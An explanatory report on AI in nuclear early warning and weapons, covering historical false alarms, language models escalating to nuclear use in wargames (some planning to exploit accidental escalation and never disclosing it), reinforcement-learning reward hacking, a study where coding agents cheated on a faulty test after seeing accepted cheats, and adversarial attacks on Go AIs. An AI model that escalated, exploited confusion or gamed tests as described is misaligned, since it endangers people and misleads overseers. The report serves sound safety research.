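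Procedures mattered as much as individual judgement. Engineers had given SAC and the Pentagon direct sensor data years before anyone on duty needed it. But procedures also prolonged the false alarms. Three minutes into the 3 June alarm, NORAD said that no sensor had detected an attack, yet the Pentagon convened two conferences after that. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for the second conference and concludes that checklists easily prevail over judgement. He also criticises SAC for starting its engines again on 6 June, when everyone knew that the system was producing errors.

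Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's response as prudent. Their argument is reasonable for starting bomber engines, which does little harm if the alarm is false and may save the bombers if it is real. It does not apply to launching missiles, which nobody can call back. But even precautions can worry the other side. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter after the 1979 alarm that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

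A well-known story suggests that a person can also come close to making the wrong decision. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. Brzezinski believed the United States had to strike back. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The details are doubtful, because the National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball, in an essay updated after more documents were released, places it in June 1980. If the story is broadly true, Brzezinski's own judgement favoured retaliation, and data from independent sensors kept him from making that call to the president.

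The historical record is also biased, because it contains only alarms that did not end in nuclear war. If one had, there might be nobody left to study it. Four threat assessment conferences are too few to rule out a substantial risk of a mistaken launch. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same alarms could have turned out worse if they had come during a serious crisis with Moscow or a Soviet missile test.

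People also cause false alarms. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a ballistic missile warning to phones across the state. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill with a recording that included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". The employee later said he thought the attack was real. The software let him send the alert without a second person's approval. Officials confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, but the correction did not reach phones for 38 minutes, partly because the agency had no plan for withdrawing a false alert. Although the warning had no connection to nuclear launch authority, it shows that adding a person to a system can add a new source of error, and that requiring a second person may help for the same reason a second sensor does.

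### What could AI improve in early warning?

AI could reduce some kinds of false alarm. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a heat signal with those of known missiles, or check sensor readings for patterns that suggest a fault.

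Such tools would have helped with some of the four alarms more than others. Software trained to recognize sunlight reflecting off high clouds might have rejected the 1983 signals. But the Soviet satellites were new and such reflections were rare, so engineers had few recordings to train it on. Simple error checks on outgoing messages would have been enough to catch the 1980 fault. In 1995, a better classifier would have confirmed that the object was a large rocket, but the Russians needed to know who had launched it and why. A reliable way of passing on Norway's notice would have been more useful.

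An alarm like the one in 1979 would be a particular problem for a learning system. No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train the system partly on simulated ones. A simulated attack might then perfectly match what the system had learned to classify as real. Older software made a similar mistake during a radar test in March 1980, when it treated a simulated target as real and NORAD convened a missile display conference, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980).

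Adding a second sensor with independent errors makes alarms more reliable than even a large improvement to a single sensor does. In the worked example, AI that cut one sensor's false alarms by a factor of 100 would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 1% to about 50%. Adding a second, unimproved sensor instead would raise it to 99% when both detect an attack.

AI could also reduce that independence. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, plans to combine satellite, radar and other data and find connections that analysts might miss. If all the data passes through one program before anyone sees it, a fault in that program can make the satellites and radars appear to agree. Podvig imagines the 1980 crews looking at an AI's assessment instead of a row of odd numbers. They could have called NORAD, but that would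 not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the program had reached its conclusion. Giving crews a separate display of the raw sensor data would preserve the check that worked in 1979 and 1980, if they had time to look at it.

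## How do AI models behave when they play leaders in a nuclear crisis?

Warning software only classifies what the sensors detect, but a system with launch authority would also have to choose a response. Researchers have begun to study how machines make such choices by having large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders of imaginary states in a nuclear crisis.

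Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models in a wargame for *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). They found that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Payne reports in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

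### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, built a longer and more complicated game. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

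On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both players moved at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. They could use that record to judge whether to believe the next signal.

The actions came from a 30-option ladder that Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models received a description of each option but not its numerical value.

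| Value | Options |
| --- | --- |
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals and threats, such as moving tactical weapons forward |
| 450 | One tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Larger nuclear attacks, still short of all-out war |
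| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy the enemy's cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The player who chose the higher action generally gained territory, and gained more when the gap was larger. A five-point lead won the game immediately. Threats at 850 and 950 gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

Payne also added random accidents. Any action at 125 or above had a 5–15% chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder. Moving tactical weapons forward (175), for example, could turn into a tactical nuclear strike (450). Only the player who had the accident knew it was accidental.

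### Nuclear use, and what the 95% counts

The wins in the table leave out the games that models played against themselves. The other rows include them.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
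| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The study's best-known figure, 95%, has been reported in two ways. In the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), it refers to signalling, while in Payne's statement in the same press release it refers to tactical nuclear use. The paper contains both figures, and both can be right. Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. At least one side took an action at 450 or above in 20 games, the exception being GPT-5.2's game against itself, which never went beyond 125. Strategic threats, at 850 or above, occurred in 76% of games.

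Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives lower figures, about 75% for tactical use and about half for strategic threats. Counting players instead of games in the table gives similar results: 76% reached 450 and 43% reached 850.

The count of 20 games may itself overstate nuclear use, because a threat at 850 also lies above 450. Payne's appendix mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in those games, nuclear weapons were used in 17 games, or 81%. Strikes were also a small part of each game. The critical LessWrong essay *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that no model took an action at 450 or above in more than 11% of its moves.

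The same essay objects to the accidents, which occurred 46 times across 18 games and could only escalate the conflict. Three games reached full-scale nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose actions at 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000, the level of full-scale nuclear war. The essay is right that these two wars are weak evidence of GPT-5.2's willingness to attack cities, although even the action at 725 meant several nuclear strikes.

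The models also never told an opponent that an escalation was unintended, although Payne prompted them to consider doing so. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. Opponents then treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most conciliatory action they took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear-level action of any kind, including a threat, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time. The scoring partly explains this reluctance to back down, since conceding meant losing territory and the rules included no compromise that both sides could prefer to fighting on.

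### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the side with more territory won. Half of the 12 games with deadlines ended well before the deadline.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, its median highest action was 175, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight. In one game over mining rights, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

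GPT-5.2's record of caution was a poor guide to what it would do when time ran out. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. Near the end of one game, Claude held a large lead and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then moved to a strategic threat and won.

The deadline may not explain the whole change, because Payne used different scenarios for the two groups of games. Two of the four deadline scenarios stated that the survival of the model's state or government was at stake, and one stated that success required nuclear action. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the mining dispute, which involved no such threat. This makes it more likely that the deadline itself mattered, though two games are too few to be sure.

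One scenario resembled the decision to launch on warning. Intelligence agencies reported that the enemy was preparing a massive first strike, and according to the prompt, whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn because it judged that its chance to act first was disappearing. In another game, Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might start the war it was trying to avoid. It opened by returning to pre-crisis positions and eventually won.

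### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Twenty-one games are too few for precise statistics. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger sample but lacks the back-and-forth of a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times per model, for a total of 380,560 responses.

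In one escalation scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model advises the United States and must pick one of five options, with no official right answer: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike.

The table gives results for the escalation scenarios. "Mixed answers" means that the five runs of one prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

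| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | All five runs agree | Mixed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.75% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.65% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 1.93% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 0.98% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.74% | 36% | 20% |
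| Qwen3 | 16% | 0.89% | 37% | 27% |

All eight models chose nuclear options less often than the 40% expected from random choice, and they almost never recommended an actual strike. But across all the models, the five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. For 11% of prompts, the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another.

Some of that inconsistency comes from how Jensen and colleagues ran the test. They shuffled the options on every run and set the temperature to 1, which allows randomness in a model's output. A lower temperature would make the answers more repeatable but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

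How often models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on the country they advised, averaging 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. GLM's rate was 55% for North Korea and 13% for the United States. These gaps may reflect real policy, because Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences bias.

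Framing had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence describing the situation as a threat to national survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Together, the sentences increased the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models' answers did not change significantly. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

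Claude never recommended nuclear use in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements in 54% of its answers, more often than five of the other seven models.

### Does the escalation come from the models or from the games?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both work on wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that it is a category error to substitute games between AI models for human ones. Wargames exist to study human judgement, they say, and a game without people provides data only about the models. This is a good objection to using such games to predict what an American president would do. It matters much less for automated launch, where the question is how the machine would behave.

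One proposed explanation for the escalation is the text the models were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express more doubt in private, but those doubts don't reach the training data. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training texts.

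Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that AI players escalate because of the rules of the games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether their results differed from Payne's because the players set their own goals or because they wrote their own moves.

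Comparing GPT-5.2's results in the two larger studies supports their suspicion. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 escalation answers. At that rate, a game of 20 decisions would lead to a deliberate nuclear strike about 0.2% of the time, yet GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in every one of Payne's deadline games. Milder scenarios in the benchmark may account for some of the difference. But the model's training was presumably the same in both studies, so the training texts alone cannot explain the difference. Payne's game gave the model an opponent, a score and a way to win by escalating.

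The rules, too, can be only part of the explanation. When the eight models answered identical questions in the benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation. Their training must have given them different tendencies, which the rules of a game can strengthen or suppress.

A list of options may also push models towards force by leaving out sensible alternatives. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Reviewers judged eight of the 40 alternatives more restrained or cooperative than the model's usual answer and four more forceful. The list therefore had some effect, but probably not enough to explain the results.

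Another common criticism is that the models have nothing to lose. The nuclear-policy scholar Tong Zhao suggested in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* that they may not understand "stakes" as humans do. Human players in a wargame face no real danger either, and League and Dawson note that such games encourage people to act more than they would in reality. Nobody can say whether these models are more or less aggressive than human leaders without having people play Payne's game or answer the benchmark's questions. Lamparth did compare models with experts, but the models were older and the game had no nuclear weapons.

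More realistic games may also produce less extreme results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the researcher Leo Keay describes simulations of specific conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, in which the model receives military doctrine and must weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use still occurred, usually when one side was about to lose the conventional war, but it tended to stay limited.

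### What applies to automated launch

These percentages do not transfer to an automated launch system, because they come from general-purpose language models answering written questions. A launch system would be designed for its task and work mainly from sensor data, and it might not contain a language model. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* quotes Payne as saying that no one is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", though strategists already use such models for advice.

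The inconsistency matters, but engineers could reduce it by running a model five times and following the majority. If each run had an independent 20% chance of recommending a launch, a majority would do so only about 6% of the time. But if the chance were 60%, voting would raise it to 68%. Repetition reduces random errors but reinforces a mistaken tendency. League and Dawson compare this to repeatedly weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer.

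Models' sensitivity to how a problem is described is harder to remove. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same crisis in different languages. Launching was always the best move under the rules, but some models recommended it far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, as Jensen and colleagues report. Several models also refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch, but all nine responded when the question was part of an academic game. A safeguard that depends on wording could fail if another program or an enemy controls the wording of the prompt.

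Developers can use the same sensitivity to make models more cautious. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two interventions requiring little expertise gave promising early results in a 14-day wargame with a small model. It is still unknown whether such restraint would last in a crisis that the developers had not tested.

The findings on deadlines apply most directly to nuclear launch, because a system that decided whether to launch on warning would have only minutes each time. Its designers would also have to give it a goal, and in League and Dawson's game a goal preceded nuclear use. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have seen it play cautiously and rarely use nuclear weapons, and might have approved it for a decision that had to be made quickly.

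The models could read the record of earlier turns, but their training had ended before the first game. GPT-5.2's median highest action rose from 175 to 900 without any change to the model's internal settings.

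## How does a reinforcement-learning system adapt, and how can that go wrong in combat?

Unlike GPT-5.2, whose internal settings stayed the same throughout Payne's games, a weapon that keeps learning during use would change its own settings. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to build such a weapon.

### States, actions, rewards and updates

A reinforcement-learning system receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then gets a number, called the reward, that scores the result. For an air-defence system, the state might be a radar contact's height, speed and transponder reply, and the actions might be to fire or to hold. The system learns a policy, which maps states to actions.

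A simple method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in state s. After each action, it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available in that state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The term in brackets is the gap between the result and the old estimate, and α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

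Suppose the estimate for firing at a certain kind of contact is −50, and the system fires and receives a reward of +10. If the engagement ends there, the γ term drops out because no later state follows. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.1 × 60, from −50 to −44.

The system usually takes the action with the higher estimate. It must sometimes try the other one, which researchers call exploration, or a wrong estimate may never get corrected. Larger systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network, and many adjust the policy directly, but they still depend on rewards and exploration. If engineers stop the updates before deployment, the policy is frozen.

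### What armed forces have done with reinforcement learning

The best-known military work comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In tests in December 2022, AI agents flew a full-size fighter, a modified F-16 called the X-62A (DARPA, 2023). An Air Force colonel said in an official video that this was the first time machine-learning agents had controlled a fighter's flight path (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2024).

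The agents had learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations that rewarded good moves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In September 2023, the X-62A began flying against a crewed F-16, at times within 2,000 feet of it. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Pilots on board could take over from the agents but never had to.

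The agents apparently flew with frozen policies. The team retrained them daily and reprogrammed the flights overnight, according to The Washington Times (2024). Engineers could also load a changed agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, or sometimes after takeoff, so the policy could change during a flight, but only if people replaced it. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the developers, says the company's agents refine their tactics "in real time", but it is describing training against simulated opponents.

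Later projects have shortened the time between training and flight. The Aviationist (2026) describes a programme in which Lockheed Martin used billions of simulated missions to train an agent to evade missiles. Students at the Air Force's test pilot school flew it at more than 100 test points, and engineers sent corrected versions to the aircraft within hours. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights by a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA's next programme will test fights between several aircraft beyond visual range.

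These tests mainly cover how to fly an aircraft. The published accounts do not describe a weapon that changes its own engagement rule during combat, so the example below is invented.

### An air-defence system that learns during a war

A ship's air-defence system gets +10 for destroying a threat, −100 if a threat hits the ship and −50 for shooting anything else. Holding fire on a harmless contact scores 0. In this simplified example, every shot destroys its target, and every threat left alone hits the ship.

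If the chance that a contact is hostile is p, firing earns 10p − 50(1 − p) on average and holding earns −100p. Firing is better when

10p − 50(1 − p) > −100p

which gives p > 50/160, or about 31%. This is the same firing threshold as before, F / (F + M), with F at 50 and M at 110.

With enough experience of both actions, the system's estimates settle near the average reward for each kind of contact. Those averages depend on how many of the contacts were hostile, so nobody has to tell the system what p is. Suppose a new contact gives radar readings that an airliner is ten times as likely to produce as an attacker. After a week in which 95% of contacts were hostile, the odds before the readings are 19 to 1 in favour of an attacker. The readings cut them to 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 66%, so the system fires.

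| Hostile share of all contacts | Chance that this contact is hostile | Average reward for firing | Average reward for holding | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 66% | −11 | −66 | Fire |
| 82% | 31% | −31 | −31 | Either |
| 1% | 0.1% | −50 | −0.1 | Hold |

The radar readings are the same in every row. A navy might want the system to learn from the hostile week, because a system that ignored it would let many attackers through. But the system's estimate is right only while the mix of traffic stays the same. It would be badly wrong after a ceasefire, or for a scheduled airliner that took off into a battle, as Iran Air 655 did.

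### When the traffic changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it encounters. Online learning is supposed to correct for it but can fail to.

Suppose peacetime has left the system with an estimate of −50 for firing at an airliner-like contact and 0 for holding. Attackers then start to imitate airliners. With α at 0.1, each hit on the ship lowers the estimate for holding, to −10, then −19, then −27. After the seventh hit in a row it is −52, and the system starts to fire.

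Then the war ends, and every such contact is a real airliner. Each shot scores −50, so the estimate for firing can never fall below −50. The estimate for holding stays at −52, because the system no longer holds and gets no new evidence about it. Since firing always has the higher estimate, the system will keep shooting at airliners until somebody stops it.

Exploration, or occasionally choosing an action at random, would eventually correct this. Holding fire once would score 0 and raise the estimated value of holding to −47, which would normally be enough to end the shooting. But a system that acts at random on 1% of contacts would hold fire on only one in 200, so on average it would fire at 199 airliners first. In peacetime, the same random choices would cause about 50 shots for every 10,000 civil aircraft. Engineers would surely forbid random shots, but then the system could discover that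 a kind of contact had become dangerous only by getting hit.

Frozen policies also have trouble with unfamiliar situations. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a small interceptor aircraft with a policy trained in simulation, where each engagement ended when the aircraft reached the target. In real flights against a virtual target, the aircraft passed through the target and kept going, and the policy sometimes made an aggressive turn to find it again. In earlier flights, the policy also received position data only 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. It still intercepted the virtual targets, so training in simulation was useful, but a real moving target was hard to keep in view.

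Good design can reduce the problem. *BVR Sim* (2026) tested frozen policies in 960 simulated fights with each of five fighter types, including one policy that had trained only on the F-16. Useful tactics carried over to other aircraft when each had its own low-level flight controller. The researchers knew in advance how the aircraft would differ, but an air-defence crew may not know how the next attack will differ from the last.

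### A reward that leaves something out

In the example, the penalty is −50 whether the system shoots down an empty drone or an airliner with 300 people aboard. If the penalty were −1,000, the threshold for firing would rise to about 90%, and the system would hold fire at 66%. Whoever sets the penalty therefore makes a large part of the decision about when to shoot.

The reward also creates an incentive its designers probably did not intend. Suppose the system can attract one more attacker, perhaps by leaving its radar on, and would destroy that attacker with probability q. Its average gain is 10q − 100(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 91%. A system that is good at defending the ship can therefore score more by provoking attacks. If the designers notice this incentive, they can remove it by dropping the +10 bonus.

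Exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a high score is called reward hacking. Real projects have also had gaps in their scoring. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that early simulations for the X-62A programme had no rule about how "not to break the airplane" by overloading it, and that the AI consistently beat human pilots in them. Engineers added the limits before the live dogfights. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) finds that researchers still reward each agent individually in simulated air combat with larger formations. That reward contains no information about how an ally is doing.

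### Who reports what the system shot?

The update rule needs a reward after every shot, but a missile may leave only wreckage in the sea, with no clear evidence of what it hit. If the crew records each destroyed contact as a threat unless somebody proves otherwise, the system will receive a reward of +10 for most of its mistakes.

Let k be the share of mistaken shots that someone later discovers. The average reward for shooting a harmless aircraft is then

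−50k + 10(1 − k) = 10 − 60k

When k is below one-sixth, this is more than the 0 the system gets for holding fire, so it will learn to shoot at everything, and its recorded results will look excellent. Official records can easily contain such errors. After the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader in Syria, the US military rejected a survivor's claim that the men in the vehicle it hit were farm labourers. A system that learned from the military's account would count that attack as a success even if the survivor was right.

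A wrong label can also spread between systems that read each other's records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

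Marking the cheats as rejected only partly deterred agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw the cheats still copied them. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and shows the agent a method that works. A warning from an honest agent worked well before anyone had accepted a cheat, but after that, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

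These were programming tasks, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the experiments cannot be used to predict how often a fleet of weapons would copy a bad shot. However, all the agents had fixed internal settings. A system with a frozen policy can still change its behaviour if it can read what other systems did and how those actions were scored.

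### Enemies who teach the system

An enemy who knows that the ship's system learns can manipulate what it learns. In the example, seven drones that imitated airliners and hit the ship were enough to make the system fire at airliners. The enemy could then stop the attacks and wait for the ship to shoot down a real airliner. Conversely, if harmless aircraft repeatedly approach like attackers and then turn away, the system may learn to hold fire, and the enemy can then attack.

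Experiments with the board game Go show how much an opponent can gain by studying a machine. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to attack KataGo, which plays better than any human. The attackers won more than 97% of their games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well themselves. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help.

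KataGo's policy was fixed while the attackers trained, whereas a system that learns during use could adapt to each new attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by repeatedly training KataGo against new attacks. They also trained it on hand-constructed positions and tried a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which used variations on the same weakness.

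An enemy in war would have far fewer practice games than these attackers did and could not see all of the defender's moves. But an air-defence system would have to learn without Go's fixed rules, fully visible board and unlimited supply of training games.

### Two learning systems facing each other

The other side may have a learning system too. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait, and each has a system that locks its targeting radar on approaching aircraft when it predicts trouble. Each system treats a radar lock from the other side as a sign of trouble.

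If navy A's system answers every ten locks with 15, and navy B's answers every ten with six, each full exchange multiplies the number of locks by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, and the confrontation dies down. If B's system then learns to answer every ten locks with eight, the multiplier becomes 1.2, and after ten exchanges there are about six times as many locks as at the start.

B has changed its behaviour only slightly, and its system's response is still weaker than the provocation. Neither navy could find the problem by testing its own system, because the result depends on a number that the other side keeps secret and that may still be changing. Developers use this kind of feedback deliberately in training. Shield AI improves its dogfighting agents by matching them against increasingly capable opponents in simulation, where nobody gets hurt and engineers can restart the fight.

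The example assumes that nobody intervenes. Officers who saw locks increasing over several days would probably call the other side. If the systems reacted to each other within seconds, the officers might not have time to call.

### Learning when the first mistake is final

A navy can switch off and retrain an air-defence system after its first wrongful shot. A system with nuclear launch authority would have no real launches to learn from, and there might be no opportunity to correct it after a wrongful launch.

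Engineers would have to train such a system on simulated data with far more attacks than occur in reality, because otherwise the data would contain almost none. The warning system in the earlier example detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If half of the simulated days contain an attack, 99.99% of the alarms in training are real. If attacks happen on one day in a million, only about 1% of the alarms in actual use are real. Engineers would need to know the true rate of attacks to correct for this difference, and nobody knows it.

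Letting the system keep learning after deployment would not solve the problem. Every alarm of a nuclear attack has so far been false, so the system would keep receiving evidence that it should ignore alarms, which would be sensible until the first real attack. After a mistaken launch, it could lower its estimate of the value of launching, but there might be no later decision for that change to improve.

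Much of the theory of RL avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that a learner can always get from any state to any other. Every mistake is then recoverable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption.

They considered learners with a strong guarantee: in any environment that a computer could simulate, the learner eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. They also assumed that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximum reward forever. Their argument has three steps:

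- The learner can never rule out that trying some course of action once more would bring maximum reward from then on. To keep its guarantee, it must therefore try every course of action again and again.
- Suppose one of those courses has at least a probability ε of destroying the learner each time. The chance of surviving N tries is at most (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 0.1%, that is 37% after 1,000 tries and about 0.005% after 10,000.
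- As the number of tries grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. The learner ends up either destroyed or in a position where it no longer has any opportunity to destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitated.

The theorem covers any event, not only the learner's destruction, so it implies that a learner with access to nuclear weapons will eventually launch them unless it loses the ability to.

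A real RL system would not necessarily start a nuclear war. A frozen policy does not explore, and a cautious learner can stop exploring once the risk outweighs the likely benefit. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. But such a system is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Its designers cannot promise both that it will learn the right launch rule and that it will never make a fatal experiment on the way.

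### Asking a person for help

A reinforcement-learning system can avoid dangerous experiments by learning from a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed a theoretical agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over decisions less and less often. Its designers must still trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they want to prevent.

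Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how much a learner needs to ask a mentor for help. In their model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of those probabilities, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They measure its performance by the gap between that chance and the mentor's.

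The first result is that a learner that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, where knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the learner find it in another. A learner that rarely asks will encounter many groups it has never asked about, and can only guess what to do in them.

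The second result is positive but needs two extra assumptions. The mentor's policy must be simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions without catastrophes, and advice about one situation must be nearly as good for similar situations. The negative result holds even with the second assumption. The learner mostly follows what it has learned, but asks the mentor whenever a situation is too different from those it has asked about. Over time, both its extra risk and the share of decisions on which it asks fall to zero.

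The share of decisions that need help may fall slowly. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, the proved upper limit on that share shrinks like T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. With ten measurements, that factor is still 0.72 after a million decisions, though a practical system might need much less help than the limit allows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to settings where an action can permanently change what happens next.

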